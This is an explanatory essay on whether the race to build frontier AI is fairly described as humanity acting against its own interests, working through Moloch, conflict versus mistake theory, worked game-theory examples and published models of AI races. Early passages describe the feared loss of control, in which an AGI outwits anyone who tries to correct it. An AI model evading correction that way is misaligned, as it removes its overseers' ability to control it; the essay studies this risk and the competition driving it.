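# Describing the AI race as humanity acting against its own interests

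## What the claim says and where it comes from

A small number of companies and governments are racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many critics of this AI race say that humanity as a whole is acting against its own interests, because it is rushing towards something that may destroy it, although hardly anybody wants that result. This description can be disputed, because the companies and governments that set the pace may reasonably expect to gain from racing while other people carry much of the risk.

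### Who is racing, and what could go wrong

The racers are the firms and states that develop frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, and choose how fast to go. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, with Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI among their rivals. Each firm is reluctant to hold its models back for safety because it fears losing ground to the others. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a financial reason to fear falling behind. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, both want to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

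The main states in the race are the United States and China. On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Chebaro, writing from outside both countries, describes the same pressure in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*: one country's slowdown gives another a chance to catch up.

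An outsider is anyone the race affects who does not choose its speed. Nearly everyone is an outsider, including most citizens of the two countries whose governments race in their name. The boundary is not exact, since a laboratory employee with stock options or a voter in an American election has some small influence and perhaps a small stake, but it is clear enough for most purposes.

The catastrophe critics mainly fear is loss of control over AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, makes this argument in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to control it or give it aims that agree with human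 ones. If they carry on at speed, they will therefore probably build it first and look for ways to control it afterwards, when it may be able to outwit anyone who tries to correct it.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is because, as Barber (2026) cautions in *The AI Race Has No Brake*, no one can reliably calculate the odds for a technology that does not yet exist. Barber reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, though Hubinger considers the danger from today's models low. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to treating the odds as fixed. He writes that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems and on how societies govern them.

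The claim that humanity is acting against its own interests fits some dangers of AI better than others. In September 2026 Amodei listed three: loss of control, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. An AI system beyond anyone's control would presumably harm its makers along with everyone else. The claim fits economic disruption much less well, because a company can prosper from the same product that puts other people out of work.

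### Moloch, the suicide race and the "we" of 2026

The best-known source of the framing is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice whom the poet Allen Ginsberg had made into an image of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for a kind of competition in which people can gain an advantage by giving up something they all value. Those who do so get ahead, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear, until everyone who remains has given it up. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but they have lost the thing they valued. Arms races are one of his examples. A country that neglects its army risks invasion, so almost every country pays for one, and the money goes to missiles that sit in silos instead of to hospitals or roads.

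His purest case is an imaginary country where the law requires every citizen to give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day. It also requires all citizens to unite and kill anyone who disobeys the law, objects to it, or fails to enforce it. The citizens are not stupid, and none of them benefits from the law. They all hate it, but each complies because he expects the others to enforce it.

Alexander does not think that competition always ends this way. Four things restrain it: spare resources, physical limits on how far people can be driven, the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters, and coordination, meaning agreements and some way to enforce them. He worries that technology weakens the first three and that coordination will not be strong enough by itself. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too gloomy, because Alexander seems to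 assume that people are entirely selfish, and the outlook improves a good deal if they are only 95% selfish.

AI appears late in the essay, in two roles. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with some arbitrary goal would be the last trap, since it would sacrifice every human value to that goal. Alexander hopes instead for a superintelligence that shares human values, which could end destructive competition permanently, but only if it were far ahead of all its rivals. This hope is in tension with the later use of his essay in arguments for slowing down.

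By 2023 that use was well established. Arkimedz's blog post *Understanding Moloch* (May 2023) set out to explain the term because it had come up several times in a podcast interview with Tegmark about slowing AI development. Two months earlier, Tegmark had organised an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

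Tegmark later attacked a strategy, recommended by Amodei among others, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain a lead over its adversaries. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the resulting contest a suicide race rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argues that both sides would lose massively as soon as either one succeeded, because it would have built a machine that neither could control. Tegmark (2024) used the phrase again in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, responding to a US congressional commission that had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, quotes him comparing the loss of control of AGI to walking off a cliff, "in which case it's game over for humanity".

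In September 2026 Amodei, whose strategy Tegmark had attacked, called for a slowdown himself. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that makes the dangers of AI worse, and that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His "we" refers fairly precisely to the companies that build the models. Other writers used the word much more broadly in the same weeks. Taylor (2026), in *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?*, writes of a technology that "we are rushing to develop", and his article includes the complaint that we do not know "where this race ends or why we are running it". Almost none of Taylor's readers are developing AI or taking part in the race. A writer can easily move from Amodei's "we" to Taylor's, but doing so attributes the conduct of a few organisations to the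 whole species.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Humanity is acting against its own interests" sounds like a single observation. It contains at least four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the others:

1. There is a subject called humanity, with interests of its own.
2. That subject acts, so that the race is something it does.
3. The outcome is bad for it.
4. The cause is a failure to coordinate, and not the fact that somebody gains.

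The argument depends little on the first claim when the outcome is extinction. Staying alive is surely among humanity's interests, whatever else they include and whether or not they amount to more than the interests of all the people in it. For any milder outcome, one has to say whose interests count and how to add them up, and people who lose their livelihoods and people who get rich will disagree about this.

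Claim 2 is stronger than it looks, and Alexander gives it no support. He writes about civilisation as though it were a person, but explains that he does so to show how little the system is like an agent. There are only people and organisations, each responding to the others. People who speak of humanity's folly also treat the system as an agent, but leave out his explanation.

The third claim needs a comparison, because hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that AI brings only harm. Amodei, for example, believes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Critics presumably mean that a fast race is worse for humanity than slower or narrower development would be, and Tegmark says so. He wants countries to go ahead at full speed with what he calls tool AI, controllable systems that serve specific purposes, and to hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. He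 also mentions a few people, among them the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who reject the third claim entirely because they regard the replacement of humans by smarter machines as a worthy next stage of evolution.

The fourth claim does most to distinguish the species-failure framing from an ordinary complaint about powerful companies. Its first half is that the racers would do better if they could all agree to slow down, and that only the lack of an agreement stops them. Its second half is that nobody comes out ahead. Alexander's imaginary country fits both halves, but several of his real examples do not. One is the subsidies that governments pay to corporations, which he puts at around $100 billion a year in the United States. Politicians may well be trapped, since those who oppose the subsidies risk losing donations to their opponents, but the corporations are not, because they receive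 the money. He also grants in passing that if machines replace human workers, a few owners of the robots might benefit while the vast majority lose.

Each of the main rival accounts of the AI race conflicts with a different part of this. Those who think the racers misjudge their own interests deny the first half of claim 4, because a racer who saw the danger correctly would slow down without waiting for an agreement. Those who see a conflict of interest deny the second half. Defenders of fast development reject claim 3 because they think the gamble may be a good one for most people. Others reject claims 1 and 2 because they doubt that humanity can have aims or betray them. Only the view that competitors are caught in a trap is consistent with all of claim 4, and even that view does not depend on humanity being able to act as a species.

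### Error or struggle

Alexander later drew a distinction that helps with the fourth claim, though he was writing about politics in general. *Conflict vs. Mistake* (Alexander, 2018) describes mistake theorists, who treat politics as medicine, with society as the patient. Everyone wants the patient to recover, but they disagree about the diagnosis and treatment. Mistake theorists value debate and expertise because they think bad policy comes from not knowing enough. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war in which blocs with different interests fight over whom the state will serve. They think the powerful already understand which policies suit them, so explaining things to them is of little use, and those who lose by the present arrangement need to organise. Alexander credits the distinction to a commenter on his blog. He leans towards mistake theory as the more helpful view in general,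 but concedes that each can be true in parts.

Mistake theorists and conflict theorists respond quite differently to the AI race. When someone says "Whoever wins AI wins," a mistake theorist will want to show them that the winner may lose control of the AI. A conflict theorist will want to know who expects to profit from the race, and won't be surprised if good arguments fail to move those people.

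*Meditations on Moloch* belongs to neither camp. Better advice would not help the competitors it describes, because each is already doing the best he can in the circumstances. The harm also doesn't come from an enemy who wants it. Alexander insists that his point about sweatshops is different from saying that capitalists are greedy, because an owner who raised wages alone would go bankrupt. The problem is the incentives, and the cure is to change them for everyone at once. Readers of *Conflict vs. Mistake* quickly noticed this gap. They pointed out that mistake theorists favour public choice theory, which explains government by the self-interest of officials and lobbies, even though it assumes conflict between special interests. Marxism, meanwhile, began with a dry account of the incentives that force capitalists to act as they do. In a follow-up carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018),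 Alexander called some of these challenges very appropriate.

People who deplore the AI race often switch between the three explanations without saying so. In 2023, Tegmark described a trap when he told The Guardian that executives were locked in a race to the bottom. A year later, he wrote an essay that presents the hope of winning an AGI race as a delusion. That describes a mistake, because people who gave up the delusion would have no reason to keep racing. In the same essay he raises the possibility of a conflict, in which the argument for scaling quickly is a self-serving way to avoid regulation. He compares that argument with those of the tobacco and oil industries, then sets the question aside.

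Amodei's call for a slowdown raises the same uncertainty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Both points can be true, since a company may be unable to slow down alone and still benefit greatly from moving fast. Whether Anthropic is trapped in any useful sense depends on whether it would be better off than it is now if every company in the race slowed down together.

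## One worked race that can be a trap, a misjudgement or a conflict of interest

Outsiders do not know exactly what a real company expects to win from racing or how much its leaders fear a catastrophe, so they cannot easily tell whether the company would be better off if every company slowed down together. An invented example makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. Its numbers are not estimates of real risks or profits. Other numbers would move the boundaries between the cases, and some would remove a case.

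### Two labs and a shared danger

Two AI labs each decide once whether to race or to pace, without knowing what the other will do. Racing brings the rewards of AI sooner, which makes the labs' total prize larger, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely. The labs split the prize equally if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it takes 80%.

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe | Total prize | Each lab's prize |
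|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 2% | 100 | 50 each |
| One races | 12% | 120 | 96 for the racer, 24 for the pacer |
| Both race | 20% | 140 | 70 each |

In a catastrophe, neither lab gets a prize. The labs' decision-makers may also lose things they value more than profit, including their own lives. Let L be this further loss as they judge it, measured in the same units as the prize. The deaths of strangers add to L only to the extent that the decision-makers care about them. If L is zero, the decision-makers mind a catastrophe only because they miss the prize.

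A lab's payoff is the average result it can expect. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the payoff is

(1 − p) × the lab's prize − p × L

When both labs pace, each has a 98% chance of a prize of 50 and a 2% chance of losing L. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs:

- Both pace: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02L = 49 − 0.02L
- Lone racer: 0.88 × 96 − 0.12L = 84.48 − 0.12L
- Lone pacer: 0.88 × 24 − 0.12L = 21.12 − 0.12L
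- Both race: 0.80 × 70 − 0.20L = 56 − 0.20L

A lab that holds back while its rival races faces the same 12% danger as the rival, for a quarter of the prize.

Three comparisons now settle how the labs will behave and whether they will regret it:

1. Mutual pacing is better for the labs than mutual racing if 49 − 0.02L is greater than 56 − 0.20L, which is true when L is above about 39.
2. Racing is the better reply to a rival that paces if 84.48 − 0.12L is greater than 49 − 0.02L, which is true when L is below about 355.
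3. Racing is the better reply to a rival that races if 56 − 0.20L is greater than 21.12 − 0.12L, which is true when L is below 436.

These thresholds divide the possible values of L into four ranges. The labs are playing a different game in each range, although the labs, the technology and the danger are the same.

### Four games from the same numbers

Suppose first that L is 20. In this table and the ones that follow, each cell gives the first lab's payoff and then the second's, rounded to one decimal place.

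| L = 20 | Second lab paces | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab paces** | 48.6, 48.6 | 18.7, 82.1 |
| **First lab races** | 82.1, 18.7 | 52.0, 52.0 |

Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so racing is what game theorists call a dominant choice. Each lab also gets slightly more when both race than when both pace, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace. Such a game is called a Deadlock. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the term more broadly, to include games in which only one player prefers mutual racing to mutual pacing. If L were 20 for the first lab and 100 for the second, the second would welcome a joint slowdown and the first would refuse.

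Even then, the second lab might be able to pay the first to agree, since it would gain 11 from the slowdown while the first would lose only 3.4. States sometimes do something similar when they bargain over several issues together, which Oye lists as one way to change a game's payoffs. The payment would not remove the temptation to cheat, however, so somebody would still have to enforce the deal.

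Deadlock arises here only because racing enlarges the total prize. If the prize were 100 however fast the labs went, mutual racing would give each lab 40 − 0.20L, which is worse than mutual pacing at every value of L. So if speed only moves profits from one company to another, labs as evenly matched as these cannot be in Deadlock.

With L at 100, racing is still dominant, but the labs now have something to regret.

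| L = 100 | Second lab paces | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab paces** | 47.0, 47.0 | 9.1, 72.5 |
| **First lab races** | 72.5, 9.1 | 36.0, 36.0 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, but each gets 36 when both race and would have got 47 if both had paced. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whether or not the other does, but both do worse when both confess than when both stay silent.

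Each suspect needs to know only his own payoffs to reach this result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A lab in the same position will race even if it knows nothing about its rival's intentions. It will also race if it is certain that the rival means to pace, because it can then get 72.5 instead of 47. Goodwill and better information are therefore not enough in a single round. The labs need a common rule that limits speed or risk for every racer. Both would vote for the rule but break it if nobody enforced it. If they expected to face the same choice many times, each could match the other's restraint or racing, which Oye considers a real help to cooperation. This helps less when one round may end in a catastrophe that leaves nobody to retaliate.

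The temptation to race alone disappears when L reaches 400.

| L = 400 | Second lab paces | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab paces** | 41.0, 41.0 | −26.9, 36.5 |
| **First lab races** | 36.5, −26.9 | −24.0, −24.0 |

A lab that is sure its rival will pace now prefers to pace too. If it expects the rival to race, it still does slightly better by racing. These preferences make this a trust game, better known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter who runs after a passing rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, which means that neither lab can improve its result by changing only its own choice. Two labs that would both rather pace can still end up racing because neither is confident that the other will pace.

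How confident a lab must be that its rival will pace depends on L. At 400, a lab should pace if it thinks the chance is more than about 39%. At 360 it needs to be about 92% sure, and at 430 a 6% chance is enough. Inspections and credible promises can help much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that learns its rival is pacing has no reason to take advantage of it.

Finally, suppose that L is 500.

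| L = 500 | Second lab paces | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab paces** | 39.0, 39.0 | −38.9, 24.5 |
| **First lab races** | 24.5, −38.9 | −44.0, −44.0 |

Pacing is now the dominant strategy. Even if its rival races, a lab should hold back, because racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 20%, and the larger prize does not make up for that. The labs can both end up pacing without a treaty or trust, as long as each understands its own position.

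Published models of AI races are much more elaborate but have similar regions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and finds that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, either can be when the risk is moderate, and only pacing is when the risk is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and also finds races, trust games and mutual pauses, depending on how bad the states think a loss of control would be.

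The thresholds of 355 and 436 depend heavily on how much a lab gains by racing alone. If the lone racer took 60% of the prize instead of 80%, the prisoner's dilemma would end at about 144 and pacing would be dominant above 172. Roussel and colleagues also find, in their model, that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The Deadlock threshold would stay at 39 because it comes from comparing two outcomes in which the labs share equally, so making victory less valuable gives labs in Deadlock no reason to prefer a slowdown.

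### What the race does to outsiders

So far the example contains only the racers. Suppose that everyone else together gains 200 from AI if there is no catastrophe and loses 1,000 if there is one. Their payoffs are:

- Both labs pace: 0.98 × 200 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 176
- One lab races: 0.88 × 200 − 0.12 × 1,000 = 56
- Both labs race: 0.80 × 200 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −40

L does not appear in these sums. Outsiders lose 216 when the labs go from mutual pacing to mutual racing, whether the labs themselves gain or lose. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who did not make it.

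Labs also impose externalities on each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from a lab's speed that the lab does not bear. He compares racing with the common rule that would be best for the labs as a group, excluding consumers' gains and losses outside the labs. That rule might therefore still allow more danger than outsiders would choose.

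The externality is easiest to see with L at 20. When both labs race instead of pacing, each gains 3.4 and outsiders lose 216. If it makes sense to add these figures, the total for everyone falls from 273.2 to 64. The labs race because they gain from it, and most of the harm falls on other people. Neither has misjudged its interests, and no failed agreement between them is to blame. If either lab counted the outsiders' gains and losses as its own, it would pace whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh similarly say that pacing would be easier to sustain in their own model, where firms care only about profits, if the firms gave any weight to losses in the rest of society.

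When L is 100, labs and outsiders all do better if both labs pace, so the labs are in a trap and outsiders also suffer an externality. But outsiders would gain far more from a common rule than the labs would. Each lab would gain only 11, so if inspections and delays lowered each lab's payoff by 15, both would rather keep racing without the rule, while outsiders would still gain 216 from it. The labs share an interest in slowing down, but it may be too weak for them to accept the kind of slowdown that outsiders need.

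These results depend on the assumption that outsiders gain 200 however fast AI arrives. Faster development might bring them new medicines or cheaper goods sooner. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, mutual racing would be better for them only if it raised their gain above 470, because 0.80 × 470 − 200 equals the 176 they get when both labs pace. If mutual racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a gain of about 238 would be enough. Someone who thinks fast development is good for most people can therefore accept the example's structure but dispute the size of the gain and the chance of catastrophe.

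### Why the race alone does not identify the game

An observer who sees both labs racing cannot tell whether L is 20 and the labs' interests conflict with those of outsiders, L is 100 and the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, or L is 400 and the labs do not trust each other. The labs' own explanations are weak evidence, because a lab that gains from mutual racing can still claim that it would slow down if its rivals did. A lab's response to an enforceable common rule would be better evidence, since the rule would help labs in a prisoner's dilemma and reduce the profits of labs in Deadlock.

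Oye warned students of international relations about this problem. He recalled that medical students are told hoofbeats are more likely to come from a horse than a zebra, and credited the political scientist Harrison Wagner with applying the same idea to states. "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock," Oye wrote, advising students to do this before trying to explain why the parties missed a mutual interest. He thought scholars had given too much attention to games in which cooperation is desirable but difficult. Deadlock had received little attention because the result is obvious once one knows what the players want.

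The disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s show why the warning is useful. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990) studied declassified American documents in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* and concluded that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, so the game had been Deadlock. Without that evidence, it looks as if mistrust or bad bargaining kept the two sides from realising a shared interest. He also criticised theories that treat each state as a single actor, because they overlook domestic pressure for arms. The same caution applies to L, since a lab's founders, investors and employees may each weigh a catastrophe differently, and the lab's conduct will depend on whose view prevails.

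Oye's advice is about the order in which to investigate explanations, and it does not show that most races are Deadlocks. An analyst who checks for Deadlock may well find a prisoner's dilemma. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson attribute arms races to several patterns of preferences, and add that imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation complicate them.

### Racing by mistake

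Errors can produce a race even where correctly informed labs would pace. Suppose the true loss from a catastrophe, L, is 500 for each lab's decision-makers, meaning that they would put it at 500 if they thought it through. Instead they imagine something like a very bad business failure and put it at 300. If its rival paces, a lab then expects 48.5 from racing and 43 from pacing. If its rival races, it expects −4 from racing and about −14.9 from pacing. It concludes that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it races. If both labs reason this way, each has a true expected payoff of −44, when it could have had 39 if both had paced.

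Misjudging the odds has the same effect. If the labs correctly put L at 500 but believe every chance of catastrophe is half its true value, they will again think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they believe the chances are a tenth of their true values, they will think they are in Deadlock and see no reason to want an agreement. A lab that overestimates the danger, on the other hand, may pace when racing would have served it better.

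People in real contests may not follow the payoffs closely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that could bring a private setback. Participants often chose unsafe development, and did so about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. Their opponent's last move predicted their choices better than the risk did. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the result does not show how people treat a danger they share with everyone else. It does suggest that people's choice to race is poor evidence that they have carefully calculated that racing benefits them.

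A lab that misjudges L is easy to confuse with one that does not care, because both would race in the same way and leave outsiders with a payoff of −40. Decision-makers who put L at 20 because they have never seriously imagined the catastrophe are mistaken about their own interests, and a good argument might change what they do. Others may have imagined it clearly and still put L at 20, perhaps because they care little about strangers or are willing to risk their own lives for the prize, and they have made no error that better information could correct.

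## The view that competitors are trapped

The people who run AI labs may understand the danger and care about it, but race anyway. Each might gladly slow down if every other lab did, but expect that a lab slowing down alone would lose its position and leave the world nearly as unsafe as before. In that case, they can produce an outcome they all reject without any of them being foolish or callous. A trapped lab may want only another year or two for safety testing, rather than to give up AI, but believe that its rivals will use the time to overtake it.

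### How careful teams end up cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this situation that economists who study AI races still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level then matters. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster.

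Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Here µ is the highest capability a team can have, and a large µ means that skill counts for much more than skimping. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e/µ. It also has a cost. With n equal teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

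s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, every team takes full precautions. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The two teams can expect 0.25 each, since the AI is safe half the time and each team wins half of those races. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and could expect 0.5. Both would therefore welcome an enforceable agreement to be careful, but neither will be careful without one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in a long race the teams would abandon their precautions step by step, each trimming its own slightly in response to the others.

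The risk depends heavily on enmity. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the race between two teams becomes completely safe and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. If it falls to 0, no team cuts safety, however many teams there are. So racers are trapped only if their interests conflict. They need not hate each other, since a team may want the winner's profits or fear what a rival would do with powerful AI. But an outsider who does not care which team wins has no reason to accept any of the extra danger, so it is a little misleading to describe the result as something humanity does to itself.

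Information makes disaster more likely in the two-team example. The chance rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. This doesn't show that secrecy makes AI races safer, because each team in the model chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other's progress and change speed at any time, and they find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal its progress for longer can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

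### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

An obvious objection is that the people racing to build AI would suffer too. A chief executive who expects AI to kill everyone has as much to lose as anyone else, and would not be alive afterwards to use any profit.

The usual reply is that a racer can remove only the risk that it adds. Imagine ten labs, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 40%. If one lab drops out, the risk falls to 37%, so that lab weighs the whole prize against three percentage points. It might refuse a 40% risk however large the prize, yet still accept adding three points. If it were the only lab, dropping out would remove the full five points, so the more dangerous its rivals are, the less its own restraint reduces the risk. All ten labs can reason this way, and each lab's decision to continue then adds to the risk that the other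 nine treat as given. Likewise, in the earlier example with two labs, a lab that joined a racing rival counted only eight of the 20 points of risk they created together.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a new technology, and the loosest choice alone determines the chance of catastrophe. A competitor that is stricter than the loosest one makes nobody safer and is less likely to win. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore loosen restrictions equally, and the one most willing to take risks determines how much restraint the group can sustain.

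Polborn also shows that the danger can become extreme even if everyone fears catastrophe far more than they value victory. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and two rivals are level. One of them can loosen its restrictions slightly, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. It would gain about 0.4 and lose about 0.1, so it loosens them. The other does the same, and they are level again. After a hundred such steps the risk is 10%, which is an average loss of 10 for each of them, and each still has only an even chance of a prize worth 1. This happens only if a small lead is nearly decisive. If it improved the chance of winning only slightly, the rivals would stop much earlier.

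Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending human life. He later settled on a limit of roughly three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn regards that precision as fantasy. The episode suggests that the risk of a shared catastrophe influences people in a race, since Compton was prepared to stop above some level of risk, but also that they will look for a level they can accept.

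Fudenberg and Koh's results are another reason not to dismiss deterrence. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up. This is why a high enough risk rules out racing in the model, even though a disaster would end both firms' profits. A shared loss can deter a racer that can reduce the danger by stopping, but it is a much weaker deterrent when someone else will carry on regardless.

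### Tan's "suicide region"

In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, somebody else always carries on. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and if one waits, the other deploys. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. In the simplest version, the player that deploys first takes the whole value and the follower gets nothing:

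- The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The follower expects −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, regardless of the size of D.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A player would rather lead than follow when V is above 12.5, but the expected benefits of deployment exceed its expected costs only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If V is 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 6 but still deploys because a follower would expect to lose 20.

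If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. The players deploy no more readily than before, but they do so at an expected loss in more situations.

A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan calls this extra benefit the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people who fear a catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to race. He sees the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, although they cannot all be right that their own lab is the safest.

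Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower can expect 40% of the value of a safe AGI. The conclusion also depends on the players never considering what would happen if both waited. Each would then get 0, which is better than the −6 that the leader expects when V is 30. Anywhere in the suicide region, a player would prefer to wait if it could rely on its rival to wait too, which makes the situation a trust game.

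Tan defends his assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He accepts that reliable monitoring could calm both sides while they are far from being able to deploy. But he expects a sprint once one gets close, because the other may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. His argument explains well why fear of catastrophe does not stop someone who is sure a rival will go ahead, but it gives much less reason to think the two could never agree to wait.

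### Racing for something not worth having

Companies may also race towards a technology that they expect to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Devoting more resources to speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while devoting more to safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. As the number of firms grows, the industry devotes more of its resources to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

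There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit. Above it, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, and above the critical number they also increase the risk. When there are few firms, Dziuda and her colleagues find, more resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed.

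This helps explain why some AI executives warn about their own products and ask for regulation while investing billions in them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a limit on everyone relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. He and his colleagues also find that a single firm can sometimes help itself by committing to caution. If the commitment is convincing, its rivals should slow down too.

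A firm acting alone can do less in Polborn's earlier model, from 2025, because its restraint makes no difference while any other firm is more reckless. The two models also differ on the effect of competition. In the 2026 model, more firms mean more danger, but in the 2025 model the danger can be greatest with two rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are many. Firms are trapped in both models, but a government that wanted to weaken the trap by merging labs would need to know which model is more accurate.

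### How much a common rule might slow the race

Gan tries to estimate the size of the effect. He follows three labs through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

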